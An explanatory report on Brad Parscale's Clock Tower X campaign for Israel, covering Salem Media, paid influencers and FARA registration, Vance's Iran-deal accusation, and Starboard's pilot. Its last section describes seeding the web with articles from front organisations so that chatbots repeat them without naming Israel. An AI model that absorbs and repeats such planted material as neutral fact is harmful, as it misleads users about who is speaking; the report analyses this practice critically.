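Through Salem Media, the campaign can reach people who have chosen to listen. Salem's hosts and commentators include Hugh Hewitt, Larry Elder, Scott Jennings and Lara Trump, the president's daughter-in-law. Parscale is Salem's chief strategy officer, and in his first contract he promised Israel a place in its programmes.

Ashley Evdokimo, who works with Parscale at Campaign Nucleus, also has both jobs. She became Salem's vice president for communications in September 2025, the month Parscale started work for Israel, and registered as a foreign agent a month later. The Intercept found both roles in public records.

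Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, asked how a registered foreign agent could be running the second-largest conservative talk network. That overstates Parscale's position, since he is Salem's strategy chief and David Santrella is its chief executive. Bannon also has a podcast that competes with Salem's shows. But he has a point about the conflict of interest, since a strategy chief helps decide what a media company does.

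Parscale and Salem deny paying hosts to say anything specific about Israel, and they say Salem's subsidiary received the $500,000 or more for online advertising. Santrella said the hosts built their careers on giving their own opinions rather than reading other people's scripts. Calcalist's *Israel’s new influence campaign brings AI into the battle for American opinion* reports much the same denials.

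The denial is plausible. Many Salem hosts supported Israel long before the contract, so there was little need to pay them to do so, and the advertising purchases match the company's explanation. But an executive can influence coverage without paying a host, such as by suggesting guests or subjects, or by deciding which shows to promote. Neither man has explained in his published comments how Clock Tower X carried out the clause about Salem's programmes, and if it only bought ads, Israel got less than the clause promised.

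The hosts' existing views also make any influence hard to detect. A researcher could compare how often and in what terms Salem's shows discussed Israel before and after September 2025, and do the same for a rival network. A change at Salem alone would suggest that the contract had an effect.

In May 2026 WaterStone, a Colorado nonprofit that already held 49.5% of the votes in Salem, said it would buy the remaining shares and take the company private. Salem may then disclose less about deals with its own executives, as private companies generally do. WaterStone's largest institutional donor is a foundation led by Tim Dunn, who founded Jackson Parker's Florida branch with Parscale and chairs the Christian advisory board of the Israel Allies Foundation. These links don't show that Israel had any part in the sale, but the sale will make Salem, Parscale's employer, more dependent on a group close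 to one of his business partners.

### Other conservative outlets

In October 2026, Israel also hired a firm called Starboard for a "persuasion pilot". Shaw reported that Starboard runs a network of conservative news sites. If those sites cover Israel, they could have a conflict of interest like the one at Salem.

*Israel's Sponsored Ads on Ted Cruz's Podcast Raise Questions of Legality* (Echols, 2026) describes Israeli-sponsored advertisements on the podcast of Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas. iHeartMedia, which distributes the podcast, has given at least $1,738,000 in "digital revenue" since 2023 to a super PAC, a political spending group, that supports Cruz. Federal law bars foreign governments from contributing to American elections, so it could be a serious legal problem if any of Israel's advertising money reached the super PAC. However, iHeartMedia's payments started about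 two years before Parscale's contract, and another of Israel's contractors may have bought the ads.

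## Are influencers being paid, and must they register as foreign agents?

One influencer told Time magazine that he took money to fight antisemitism online. But none of the payments reported from Clock Tower X's filings went to an influencer or an influencer agency, and Parscale says he hired no influencers for Israel. Other companies working for Israel have contracts that include plans to pay influencers, and these are easy to confuse with his.

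An influencer paid by a foreign government to promote it to Americans generally has to register as a foreign agent, even if the money passes through several companies first. It is less clear whether influencers are being paid in this campaign.

### The conflicting accounts

Time's investigation relied on three unnamed people familiar with the campaign. According to the passage that Common Dreams quoted, they described a network of firms that Parscale owned, created or oversaw. In private group chats, conservative influencers received suggested wording for posts on X, Instagram and TikTok, and their pay depended on the "impressions and engagement" the posts generated.

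The claim is more credible because three sources agree on it, but readers can't tell how they knew about the payments or whether any of them had a quarrel with Parscale. Copies of the group chats or payment records would be much stronger evidence, but none of the summaries of Time's article mentions any.

Eyal Yakoby, who has a large following on X, told Time under his own name that he had been paid for combating antisemitism online, but never for promoting views he did not already hold. He described the arrangement as "more like a collaboration" than having an agency. Ynetnews, which reported his remarks, did not identify the company that paid him. His account does not establish that the money came from Israel or that anyone suggested what he should write.

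Parscale told Time that supporters of Israel didn't need his money, and compared paying them to paying "the sun to rise". He might not have needed to pay anyone, but that doesn't show that nobody was paid. Companies often pay people to recommend products they already like, and Yakoby describes much the same arrangement.

Parscale gave the Wall Street Journal a more direct denial, saying, according to Ynet, that he did not hire influencers for Israel. This could be completely true, or true only in a narrow sense if a company he had invested in paid them or if they were working for a different client. The disagreement became more serious after a US official accused the campaign of organising posts against Trump's agreement with Iran, an accusation Parscale also denies.

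### Parscale's stake in Influenceable

Parscale is an investor in a company that pays influencers for posts. Ynet called it "Influentable", almost certainly a misspelling of Influenceable. The Jerusalem Post's *Fmr. Donald Trump aide linked to Israeli campaign seeking conservative backing* quotes a passage from Time that lists Influenceable among the firms that the three sources said were involved.

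The Texas Tribune (2023) reported that Influenceable registered in Delaware in August 2022 and advertised a partnership with Campaign Nucleus, Parscale's political technology company. In June 2023, Influenceable sponsored an event in Fort Worth for about a dozen young conservative influencers, where Parscale and the oil billionaire Tim Dunn spoke. Over the following weeks, Parscale and nine other attendees posted at least 50 times about the film *Sound of Freedom*, often with the same talking points and hashtags.

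That summer, recruitment messages from Influenceable offered $50 for sharing a post by Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, who was facing an impeachment trial. At least two conservative influencers shared it, though the Tribune did not establish that they had accepted the offer. Legal experts told the newspaper that the company's methods did not appear to break campaign finance or political advertising rules.

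These methods are close to what Time's sources described, except that the Texas offer was a flat fee, while the later payments supposedly depended on reach. The resemblance makes the sources' account more believable, but it is not evidence that Influenceable ever worked for Israel.

### What the filings leave open

Influenceable was not among the companies The Intercept found in Clock Tower X's May 2026 statement, which partly supports Parscale's denial. But The Intercept's figures don't account for all the money, and a company it did name, such as Portman Road Strategies, could have paid influencers out of its own fee, though there is no evidence that any of them did.

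The May statement also came too early to include any payments for posts about the Iran agreement, which Trump's government reached in June. The next statement could include them.

Yakoby's name is not on any of the workers' forms the U.S. Department of Justice lists for Clock Tower X between 18 May and 2 August. He might have filed at another time, and he would have had to register only if he was working for Israel.

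In July, Parscale told the Washington Examiner, "Everything I created and did is publicly disclosed through the FARA process." Reporters can check this claim against Clock Tower X's FARA filings. If the firm used Israel's money to pay influencers, the filings should show those payments and include any wording it gave them to post. If Time's sources are right and those records are missing, Parscale's claim is wrong.

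### The Esther Project

The best-documented plan to pay influencers was made by another company, Bridges Partners, which two Israeli consultants, Uri Steinberg and Yair Levi, set up in Delaware in June 2025. Its influencer campaign for Israel's Foreign Ministry, called the "Esther Project", had a budget of up to $900,000 and was due to run until November 2025. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank whose plan to combat antisemitism is called "Project Esther", told Responsible Statecraft that the two had no connection.

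The project is easy to confuse with Parscale's because Havas Media manages both contracts. Sludge (2025) found that Havas was using three American firms for Israel, all formed that summer.

Many reports that Israel was paying influencers about $7,000 a post relied on an estimate by Responsible Statecraft, not a rate in the contract. HonestReporting, which questioned the figure, explained that Responsible Statecraft subtracted administrative and production costs from the budget and divided the remaining $552,946 by 75 to 90 posts.

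The estimate of 75 to 90 posts may be far too low. It fits 25 to 30 posts a month from the whole group of influencers over three months, but JTA (2025), a Jewish news agency, reported that Bridges planned to take on three to six influencers at a time and expected *each* of them to post that often. The difference greatly changes the price, as this table shows for the 14 to 18 influencers that Responsible Statecraft counted.

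| Assumption | Posts | Average per post |
|---|---|---|
| The group makes 25 to 30 posts a month for three months | 75 to 90 | $6,144 to $7,373 |
| Each influencer makes 25 to 30 posts in one month only | 350 to 540 | $1,024 to $1,580 |
| Each influencer makes 25 to 30 posts a month for three months | 1,050 to 1,620 | $341 to $527 |

If JTA's reading is right, $7,000 is probably several times too high. All of these figures also depend on the assumption that Bridges spent its full budget.

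The early payments that Bridges disclosed were much smaller. The American Conservative's *Israel Pays Evangelicals with Trump Ties to Create Pro-Israel Content* reports payments of $7,880 to the company of Matt Brown, an evangelist with a million Facebook followers, $2,000 to another consultant, and $2,000 to a marketing company as a "pre-payment for future content generation". The magazine did not identify anyone who had taken money for posts.

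The article also suggests a link to Parscale, but the evidence is weak. Brown has written a column for a magazine owned by Salem Media, where Parscale became an executive in 2025. Many evangelical authors have written for Salem, so Brown's column does not show that Parscale was involved in the Esther Project.

Only Steinberg registered individually for Bridges, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) received the form on 26 September. In late 2025 the Quincy Institute and Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, asked the Justice Department to make Bridges disclose the influencers' names, addresses and contracts. The two groups argue in their letter (Public Citizen, *FARA Complaint Alleges U.S-Based Social Media Influencers Are Acting as Agents*) that 14 to 18 people broke the law by not registering.

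The complaint may be right about the law, but it treats the contract, which shows only what Bridges planned, as proof that the work took place. To show that a particular influencer broke the law, the department would need to know who they were, what they had agreed to do and whether they had posted anything.

### Other contractors

Cleveland-Stout's *Groups demand Israeli influencers register as foreign agents* lists two more firms with similar plans. Israel hired Genesis 21 Consulting in August 2025 for work that included "influencer outreach". Show Faith by Works, whose $3.2 million plan targeted evangelical Christians, said in a filing that it would hire influencers "in exchange for favorable coverage". Israel's Foreign Ministry later told the newspaper Haaretz that claims of an agreement with the firm on payments to influencers were false. By July 2026 the firm's founder said it had changed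 its plans and was spending most of the money on a mobile museum.

Yoav Davis, who founded the Instagram page @Jews_of_NY (193,000 followers), did register as a foreign agent. His marketing company has worked for Israel managing influencers. But according to Ynet's summary of the Wall Street Journal's investigation, he doesn't disclose whether Israel paid for his posts or travel. He did not respond to the Journal.

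Davis's company, Davis Media NY, registered on 12 October 2025. But its registration form (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025) dates its contract through Havas to 16 January 2024, almost 21 months earlier. A second contract, through L.D.R.S. Group, dates from February 2024. FARA allows ten days to register, so Davis seems to have filed very late, unless the work that the law covers started long after he signed.

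The Journal also found that a company owned by Stefanie and Caleb Rouse, who post about marriage and Christianity, received $4,500 from an Israeli contractor for "strategic marketing promotion". The documents do not mention payment for posts, and the Rouses did not comment.

### What makes an influencer a foreign agent?

FARA can apply to influencers who act at the "order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal, even if the instructions come through other companies. It also covers people who act for someone whose activities a foreign principal directs or largely finances. An influencer who works for a contractor hired by Havas on Israel's behalf can therefore be Israel's agent without speaking to an Israeli official.

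The work that can require someone to register as a foreign agent includes political activities and publicity. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Short Form Registration Statement* (2026) defines political activity as anything a person believes will, or intends to, influence American officials or "any section of the public" on American policy or a foreign government's interests. Publicity is even broader, because the law defines a "publicity agent" as someone who publishes information of any kind. Even a video about beaches in Tel Aviv could count if Israel's government ordered it.

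Workers at a registered firm use the short form to report what services they provide and what they receive in return. Clerical staff and people who do nothing to further the foreign principal's interests don't have to file. In July 2026, a graphic designer at Clock Tower X filed a short form. It would be strange to require registration from a post's designer but not from an influencer paid to show it to 100,000 followers.

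Some influencers might hope to use one of FARA's exemptions. American news organisations are exempt only if no foreign principal finances or directs them, so this would be little help to a podcaster who took Israel's money for coverage. The exemption for religious work could appeal to evangelical influencers, but the Justice Department's rules withdraw it from anyone who engages in political activities for the foreign principal. The trade exemption covers private, nonpolitical business, so it would not apply to defending a government's conduct in a war.

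Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute thinks the basic case is simple. He said in Responsible Statecraft's *Who are the 'influencers' Israel is paying $7k per post?* that people paid by a foreign government to influence Americans on its behalf should register. An anonymous lawyer who specialises in FARA agreed that the influencers would have to be "disclosed somewhere", possibly on a short form. The Quincy Institute has campaigned against Israel's influence operations, but this reading closely follows the law's wording.

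### Three hypothetical influencers

Suppose a contractor for Israel sends Anna, who lives in Ohio, a finished post urging Congress to approve more military aid, and pays her $500 to publish it. Anna has to register as a foreign agent because she is being paid to carry out a specific request and the post is plainly political. This is true even if she agrees with every word or the payment comes from an American company.

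It would be harder to decide whether Anna must register if the contractor had hidden its client from her. She might argue that she could not have acted at Israel's request without knowing that Israel was involved. The government would also struggle to prosecute her, because FARA's criminal penalties apply only to people who break the law "willfully".

Ben receives $2,000 a month from the same contractor to "combat antisemitism", and nobody tells him what to write. If everyone understands that the job includes defending Israel, he very probably has to register too, because he can be a publicity agent even if he chooses his own words. Believing what he writes doesn't exempt him. The Justice Department's 2020 guidance lists a person's own views as one of several factors it considers, along with whether the foreign principal paid them and how specific its request was.

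The answer is less clear if Ben posts only about attacks on synagogues in the United States and never mentions Israel. He could say he works for American Jews rather than for a foreign government. But Clock Tower X registered for a campaign whose stated purpose is to combat antisemitism. If Ben's money came from a private donor with no link to Israel's government, he would have no foreign principal and no duty to register, which is why it matters who paid Yakoby.

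Carla takes no money, but she copies a sentence she likes from a group chat where the contractor suggests wording. FARA does not require payment, because acting at a "request" is enough. But in 1982 a federal appeals court, ruling on an Irish-American group that raised money for Northern Ireland, said that a request falls between a command and a plea. A message asking thousands of sympathisers to share a post looks more like a plea. Carla probably doesn't have to register for copying one sentence, but she might if the contractor had recruited her personally, set her a schedule and checked that she kept to it.

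No clear line separates those two versions of Carla. A broad reading of "request" would make many Americans foreign agents for repeating an embassy's arguments, which would raise serious free speech problems. But under a narrow reading, a government could secretly run a large campaign through volunteers, undermining the openness that the U.S. Department of Justice considers the law's main purpose.

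Free travel makes unpaid cases even harder to judge. Israel's Foreign Ministry put $86,000 towards an August 2025 trip for influencers, one of whom said afterwards that he was now "fine with sending them weapons". The short form has a box for any "other thing of value", so a free trip could count as compensation. But governments routinely give reporters access to places they control. Columbia Journalism Review described how Israel let the influencer Eitan Fischberger report from Gaza, and he says Israel did not pay him. Guests do not have to register because of a trip or visit if they promise nothing in return.

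### Labels and the rules on endorsements

Registered influencers also have to label their posts. FARA experts told Responsible Statecraft that the label could go in the post or on the influencer's profile. Rod Blagojevich, the former governor of Illinois, already labels his X posts for Republika Srpska, the Serb-run part of Bosnia. Responsible Statecraft searched X, TikTok and Instagram for the standard statement with Bridges Partners' name and found nothing. The search would have missed labels with different wording, but the result suggests that the Esther influencers were either not labelling their posts or not yet posting.

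A label on a profile is much less useful than one on the post. People usually see posts in a feed, where the profile label isn't visible, and the label is lost when other users copy a video.

Under separate rules from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, influencers should "make it obvious" when they have a "material connection" with a brand, such as payment or a family relationship. The FTC's authority covers commerce, so the rules would apply to someone Israel paid to recommend hotels in Eilat, but they are poorly suited to political opinions. Experts told The Texas Tribune that regulators could do little to force more disclosure of paid political messages.

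American candidates use the same gap. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026) reports that viewers often have no way of knowing about the payments. An influencer working for Israel therefore has a stricter duty to disclose who is paying than many influencers working for American politicians. This may be one reason some don't realise they have to register, since concealing the client is normal in much of their other political work.

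### Is anyone likely to enforce the law?

Deliberately failing to register can bring up to five years in prison, while failing to label material carries at most six months. But in February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to limit criminal FARA charges to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". An influencer who posts publicly under her own name hardly fits that description, so prosecution for failing to register became much less likely, though the duty to register remains.

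Even before the change, prosecutors had focused on the people behind such campaigns. In September 2024 they charged two employees of RT, Russia's state broadcaster, with secretly funding Tenet Media, a company in Tennessee. Fortune (2024) reported that Tenet's six main influencers had more than 7 million YouTube subscribers and that one contract included a fee of $400,000 a month. The influencers said they did not know the money was Russian, and prosecutors did not charge them. People working for Bridges would find it harder to argue that they did not know about the foreign funding, because its registration names Israel's government.

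Bondi also told the department's FARA Unit to focus on civil enforcement, new rules and public guidance. Civil enforcement could work well against a registered contractor. If the department notifies a firm that its registration is incomplete, the firm has ten days to correct it or stop working for the foreign principal. The complaint against Bridges asked for this kind of correction.

It is hard to tell how often the department does this. Early in 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has long pressed for stronger enforcement, asked the department how many civil FARA cases it had opened and closed since January 2021. A year later Weissman (2026), of Public Citizen, told a House committee that the Trump administration had weakened several agencies that deal with foreign influence, including the Justice Department's Public Integrity Section.

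The department also proposed new FARA regulations in January 2025, mainly on exemptions and labels. In *Public Citizen Comments to DOJ on Proposed Rulemaking*, Holman called the law "loosely-worded". Clearer rules on labels would help influencers who know they are foreign agents, but would not settle whether someone like Carla is one.

In June 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the government cannot sue to make people register after they have stopped working for a foreign principal. Prosecutors can still bring criminal charges for the earlier failure to register, but Bondi told them to avoid such cases. If the Esther Project ended on schedule in November 2025, the government may already have lost its best chance to make the project's influencers register.

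## How have politicians in the United States and Israel reacted?

In July 2026 Vice President JD Vance accused an Israeli-funded campaign of trying to wreck the agreement he had been negotiating with Iran. He clearly meant Parscale's campaign, although he didn't name it. Parscale denies the charge, and there isn't enough public evidence to show who is right. Israeli officials complained that they had paid Parscale a lot of money while Israel's position in America kept getting worse.

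### The June agreement

The United States and Iran reached a temporary ceasefire deal on 17 June, less than four months after the war began. Axios' *MAGA hawk mutiny deepens Trump's isolation on Iran* (2026) quoted a White House spokeswoman, Olivia Wales, as saying the memorandum would end the fighting, reopen the Strait of Hormuz and make Iran commit to giving up its nuclear ambitions. The article came out the same day, so some of Trump's most hawkish supporters were in open revolt within hours of the deal.

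Trump's aides had expected his supporters to celebrate the deal. Instead, a senior US official following the reaction online saw MAGA influencers denouncing it, many at almost the same moment and in similar language. The official began collecting screenshots and eventually claimed to have traced the posts to Parscale, according to The Jerusalem Post's account of Time's investigation.

In mid-July, Time published an allegation that influencers received suggested wording and payment through Parscale's network. A senior US intelligence official told the magazine that the influencers were trying to "build momentum to change the President's view", and that the effort "can't be dismissed as inconsequential". Raw Story's *Rattled White House fears ex-aide took millions for op* (2026) reported that a White House spokesperson declined to comment, saying they were unaware of the campaign. Parscale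 had registered with the Justice Department ten months earlier, in a filing that White House staff could have looked up.

### Vance's charge and Parscale's denial

Vance repeated the story on Joe Rogan's podcast on 15 July. He described a "very discreet, extremely well-funded campaign" to derail the negotiations, and said that people paid through it were attacking him "viciously" for pursuing the president's objectives. He said they wanted the war to go on indefinitely and accused him of taking orders from Qatar or from the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. The Jerusalem Post quotes him in *JD Vance says Israeli funded campaign attacked him over Iran deal*.

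The only source Vance gave for the payments was Time's article, which he said "lists a bunch of people who have quite literally been paid". But in a detailed summary of the article, Ynetnews identified only one paid influencer, Eyal Yakoby, who said the money was for combating antisemitism.

Vance was more cautious about Israel's government, attributing the money to "certain elements" within it. He said he didn't mind foreign governments trying to influence American policy, because allies and enemies alike do it, but he was bothered by American leaders letting that influence affect their judgement. The Washington Examiner reported that he had accused Israel of specifically asking Parscale to undermine the talks, which goes further than his published words.

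Parscale replied the next morning. "There isn't a single shred of evidence that I acted against the Administration," he told the newspaper. He also said his effort began three years earlier, under President Joe Biden, because he "saw a rise in Jewish hatred". That was mid-2023, more than two years before the contract, so he must have been including earlier work. The Examiner pointed out that Clock Tower X had registered months before the war with Iran.

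Israel hired Parscale before anyone had negotiated the deal, so it didn't hire him to oppose it. The dates don't show what his company did in June 2026, because the campaign had changed a good deal by then. Sludge found that the campaign had started publishing articles in favour of the war.

In his statement to Time, Parscale blamed unnamed officials for "manufacturing a conflict" between him, Trump and Israel. He has a point about the sourcing, since every official who accused him in the article was anonymous, and he can't easily answer accusations without knowing who made them or what their evidence is.

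### Other reactions to the charge

Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who criticises both Israel and the Trump administration, believed Vance's charge but doubted his motives. He told the Washington Examiner that Israel pays influencers to target anyone who threatens its American funding, and that Vance "might be getting a taste of what I got". Massie was referring to pro-Israel groups' efforts to remove him from Congress. He also said Vance wanted to distance himself from the administration's policy so that he could run for president in 2028.

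Massie's own experience is weak evidence about Parscale. American groups may spend money to defeat a congressman whether or not a foreign government likes the result, because they are taking part in an American election. A contractor spending Israel's money is in a different legal position, and Massie conflated the two.

In *Vance's rambling about Israeli conspiracies to tank the Iran deal*, an opinion article in Britain's Jewish Chronicle, Green (2026) accused the vice president of shifting the blame for a failed agreement onto Israel. Vance did have a reason to blame someone else. Axios had observed in June that the deal might hurt him more than Trump, who could present himself as the president who took on Iran. That motive doesn't make Vance's accusation false, but he produced no documents to support it.

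Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, also used Time's report. After Trump accused China of meddling in American elections, Araghchi asked on social media about Israel's campaign "to bamboozle the US administration into an unwinnable war of choice", Common Dreams reported. Time's allegation was about posts in June, nearly four months after the war started, so it is not evidence that Parscale helped cause the war.

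### What evidence is public?

Vance's accusation combines several claims, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

| Claim | Public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Israel paid Parscale's company | Contracts and a statement of receipts | Nothing important |
| The campaign published material about Iran | Copies that Clock Tower X filed | A full record of its text conversations |
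| It paid influencers | Three unnamed sources; one named influencer who was paid by someone | Payment records, the group chats |
| Its influencers attacked the June deal | One unnamed official's account | The screenshots, the names, the method of tracing |
| Someone in Israel's government ordered the attacks | Vance's statement | An instruction, or a witness to one |

The campaign was trying to influence opinion about Iran. In April, Clock Tower X (2026) sent an email from "The Truth about Iran" that directed readers to the campaign's website of the same name. Texts from Friends for Peace asked people how they thought the peace talks with Iran would affect global security, according to Ynet's summary of the Wall Street Journal's investigation. The question is neutral, but in earlier conversations arguments for Israel's position followed a neutral question.

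Parscale's phrase "not a single shred" is also too strong. In June the campaign's site Justorium defended Israeli strikes on Iran that Trump had asked Netanyahu not to carry out. An administration official could reasonably call that acting against the president's wishes. But this was one article on a website with few visitors, which is very different from secretly paying people to attack the vice president.

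The posts are the weakest part of the case. Their near-identical wording is good evidence that the influencers didn't all write independently, but poor evidence of who supplied the words. Parscale's network could have sent them out, but so could an advocacy group or another of Israel's contractors, or the influencers could have copied one popular commentator. Hawks openly opposed the deal on the day it was made, so plenty of people had a reason to post against it without being paid.

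The official could narrow this down by publishing the screenshots with their times. If one influencer posted first and the rest followed over several hours, they more likely copied the wording. If thirty people posted the same sentence within ten minutes, someone probably sent it to them. Comparing influencers on Parscale's alleged payroll with others who had equally hawkish views would also help. If both groups used the wording equally often, the payments probably don't explain it.

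The charge is plausible but unproven until someone publishes such material. Parscale allegedly had the means to organise the posts, and his client had little reason to like the deal. That justifies an investigation, but Vance spoke as if one had already confirmed the charge.

### Anger in Israel

"We are pissed at Brad Parscale," an Israeli official told Time. "He was supposed to make things better." The official said Israel had paid Parscale lots of money and that "things have only gotten worse".

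Israel's Foreign Ministry has said less in public. It didn't respond when Axios asked about the chatbot work in April, so its views on Parscale are known mainly through anonymous officials. One ministry employee had been much more positive on LinkedIn the previous winter. Responsible Statecraft quoted him as saying that earlier public diplomacy had mostly failed and that "in the past year, we began to fight back seriously".

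The two officials may have been judging different things. An official who runs a programme can judge it by how many videos, websites and advertisements it produces, and by that measure the campaign had done a lot. The official who spoke to Time was considering Israel's standing in the United States. The LinkedIn post also came months earlier, before the war with Iran and before the campaign had annoyed anyone in the White House.

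The anger may also come from the friction Parscale has caused with the Trump administration, even if every accusation against him is false. Time, as quoted by Raw Story, reported that he won the contract partly because of "the perception" that he "remained close to Trump". By July, however, the vice president was complaining about Parscale's campaign to Joe Rogan's audience.

### Does falling approval mean the campaign failed?

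The official is right that things got worse, but judging whether the campaign had any effect requires knowing how far American opinion would have fallen without it.

Unfavourable views of Israel rose by seven percentage points in the year to March 2026, in Pew's surveys. If they would have risen by eight points without the campaign, Parscale changed the views of one adult in a hundred, or more than 2.5 million people, but the official would still have seen a terrible poll. The poll could not have shown that effect, because two surveys of about 3,500 people can easily differ by two points by chance.

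It is better to compare the campaign's targets with everyone else. In Pew's figures, the closest group to the young conservatives Israel wanted to keep is Republicans under 50. Unfavourable views of Israel also rose by seven points in this group. If the campaign had been working very well, one might expect a smaller rise there than among adults generally.

This comparison is evidence against a large effect, but it isn't conclusive. Support for Israel may have had more room to drop among younger Republicans than among Democrats, most of whom already disliked Israel. And Pew surveyed people in March, just before the scheduled payments to Clock Tower X tripled.

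The same reasoning would apply if the polls had improved. A lasting ceasefire could raise Israel's standing more than advertising could, even if Parscale claimed the credit.

### "Other countries do it too"

In the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*, Parscale mainly defends the campaign by saying that it answers false claims by Iran. The campaign has made a similar argument about pro-Palestinian accounts in its texts.

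Time acknowledged that Russia, Iran and China run online influence operations in the United States. It would be odd to expect Israel alone to let others argue its case, and Vance accepted this when he called such efforts "the nature of the beast". That justifies having a campaign, but each claim in it still has to be accurate, and an influencer paid by Israel would have the same duty to register regardless of what Iran does.

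A US intelligence official quoted by Time thought the campaign was also unusual because it targeted the president's own political base, not swing voters or the general public. That could give a small operation a lot of influence, since a president may ignore his opponents' complaints but has to worry when his supporters seem to be deserting him. If some of those supporters were posting for money, he would get a false picture of what his voters wanted.

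Some Israeli journalists are sceptical of the approach. The magazine +972 sees the spending on AI as a sign that traditional lobbying no longer works. Calcalist, a business newspaper, described Israel as one of the most aggressive governments in this kind of persuasion and noted that Israel's image among Americans had deteriorated sharply.

### Clock Tower X workers and a Senate campaign

Just before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Drop Site News reported that two people working on Mike Rogers's Senate campaign in Michigan, Abigail Ronson and Jesse Stokes, were also registered as foreign agents under Clock Tower X. Rogers, a Republican, was running against the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed for the seat of retiring senator Gary Peters.

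The story drew more attention because Haley Stevens, a Democratic congresswoman whom AIPAC had backed, unexpectedly endorsed Rogers on 1 November. Common Dreams' *Two Registered Agents of Israel Are Working for Mike Rogers’ Senate Campaign* (2026) relayed Drop Site's report that both agents stood behind her during the endorsement. International Business Times UK's *Two Registered Foreign Agents for Israel* (2026) mentioned only one of them, a campaign spokesperson, being photographed at the event.

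Justice Department records show that Ronson and Stokes each filed a form for the Israel project. Their roles with Rogers are less certain. According to EconoTimes, Drop Site described Ronson as a spokesperson for Rogers's campaign and inferred from data embedded in press releases that Stokes had written them. But a Rogers spokesperson told The Daily Beast in June that Ronson was not on the campaign's staff. Both accounts could be right. Drop Site said that Ronson and Stokes worked for Convergence Media, a company the campaign had hired, so Ronson could have spoken for the campaign without being on its staff.

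Ronson and Stokes did not immediately respond to Drop Site, nor did another Rogers spokesperson when asked whether the campaign knew about their work for Israel.

Some overlap of this kind was almost inevitable. The Intercept had found that most of Clock Tower X's team worked at Convergence, which earns its income from Republican campaigns. FARA allows registered agents to take other clients, and EconoTimes correctly noted that the filings don't show Israel financing or directing any work for Rogers.

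Foreign governments may not contribute to American elections, so it would be much more serious if Israel's money had paid for the time that Ronson or Stokes spent on Rogers. Convergence's invoices and timesheets could show whether it did. Even if it did not, voters had a reasonable interest in knowing that people who spoke and wrote for a Senate candidate were also working for a foreign government. That information was public, but finding it required searching the Justice Department's website for their names.

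The report came too late to affect many votes, because early in-person voting in Michigan ended on 1 November. Leah (2026), a pseudonymous writer on Substack, called the election result proof that Michigan's Senate seat "was not for sale". The result can't prove that, because millions of people voted based on many issues.

Raw Story reported that Noah Kai Newkirk, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Arizona, has accused Parscale of helping a foreign power intervene in a Democratic primary. This accusation, like Vance's, needs independent evidence.

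### Starboard's "persuasion pilot"

Israel hired another American firm with links to Trump shortly before the midterms. Starboard, whose legal name is Olympic Media, is a digital marketing company in Virginia that has received money from Trump's joint fundraising committee. Shaw reported that it signed a $500,000 contract on 13 October with LDRS Group, an influencer marketing firm in Tel Aviv acting for Israel. Starboard filed the contract with the Justice Department on 28 October, 15 days after signing, so it seems to have missed FARA's ten-day deadline, unless it started working for Israel after signing.

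Starboard says it has a database of more than 25 million verified conservatives. It also says it acquired the users of Parler, a social network popular with the American right, when it bought the platform in 2023. It runs political websites and social media channels, including PolitiBrawl. Israel is therefore paying for access to much the same audience that Parscale promised to reach.

The pilot's schedule doesn't fit well with an attempt by Israel to influence the midterms, although the date of the filing may make people suspect one. The pilot lasts 120 days and starts with choosing an audience and measuring its views. If it began on the day of signing, it would run until 10 February 2027, with only the first three weeks before the vote.

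Starboard has to measure its results with polls and "sentiment analysis", then calculate the cost of each "converted voice". This looks like an attempt to find out whether its campaign works, which Israeli officials didn't know about Parscale's. Polls before and after the campaign won't show this without a comparison group, but Starboard has 25 million names and could easily create one by picking some people at random and sending them nothing.

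The contract is much smaller than Parscale's. It is worth about $125,000 a month, while Clock Tower X's last known work order was for $4.5 million. It goes through LDRS instead of Havas, and Shaw's report doesn't connect it with Parscale. Starboard registered three days before Clock Tower X's work order ran out. Israel may have been looking for a replacement, or testing another supplier while it decided what to do about Clock Tower X.

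## Is this manipulation, and what have AI companies done about it?

Israel's campaign is legal publicity, but "manipulation" is a fair word for one part of it, in which a government contractor presents its articles as the work of eleven separate organisations. Chatbots make this worse when they repeat the articles without mentioning Israel. AI companies have said little about the campaign, and the fixes they have described mostly deal with individual answers.

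Parscale told the Washington Examiner that getting accurate information into AI systems matters because of "how these systems now shape public understanding". Craig Holman, a lobbying expert at Public Citizen, told the newspaper that Israel's efforts were "anything but normal lobbying activity". He called the manipulation of search results "a step I have never heard of taken before" by any lobbying interest, foreign or domestic.

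Parscale's claim that this isn't a "foreign influence campaign" is hard to accept, since a foreign government is paying him to change what Americans think. But governments also do this openly through embassy press offices and tourism advertisements, so whether the campaign is manipulative depends on how it tries to influence people.

### The case for ordinary public relations

The best argument in the campaign's favour is its openness. Anyone can read the contract and the filed copies of the articles. Even the Washington Examiner, which called the sites "front websites", acknowledged that Parscale and Israel had been more transparent than many foreign agents.

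Businesses also write for chatbots. Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* compared the work on the Hanover Institute to marketing toothpaste, with a country as the product. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Responsible Statecraft, Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, told companies that a chatbot describes their type of product "in one confident paragraph" and that most brands don't know how that paragraph is put together.

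Commercial practice is a good defence of writing for chatbots, but not of inventing organisations. A toothpaste maker that rewrites its website for chatbots still has its brand name on every page. If it created eleven dental research sites and named itself only in the small print, people would object to that too.

The campaign could also improve some answers, because an accurate page on a neglected subject can be useful whoever pays for it. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that he and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data.

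Supporters of the campaign can also point out that chatbots never had a neutral set of sources to begin with. Wack told NPR that unbiased information "was never really a state of affairs", even with traditional search engines. Newspapers, UN agencies and advocacy groups all influence what chatbots find, and Israel is entitled to compete with them, although most of them do this under their own names.

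### The case for manipulation

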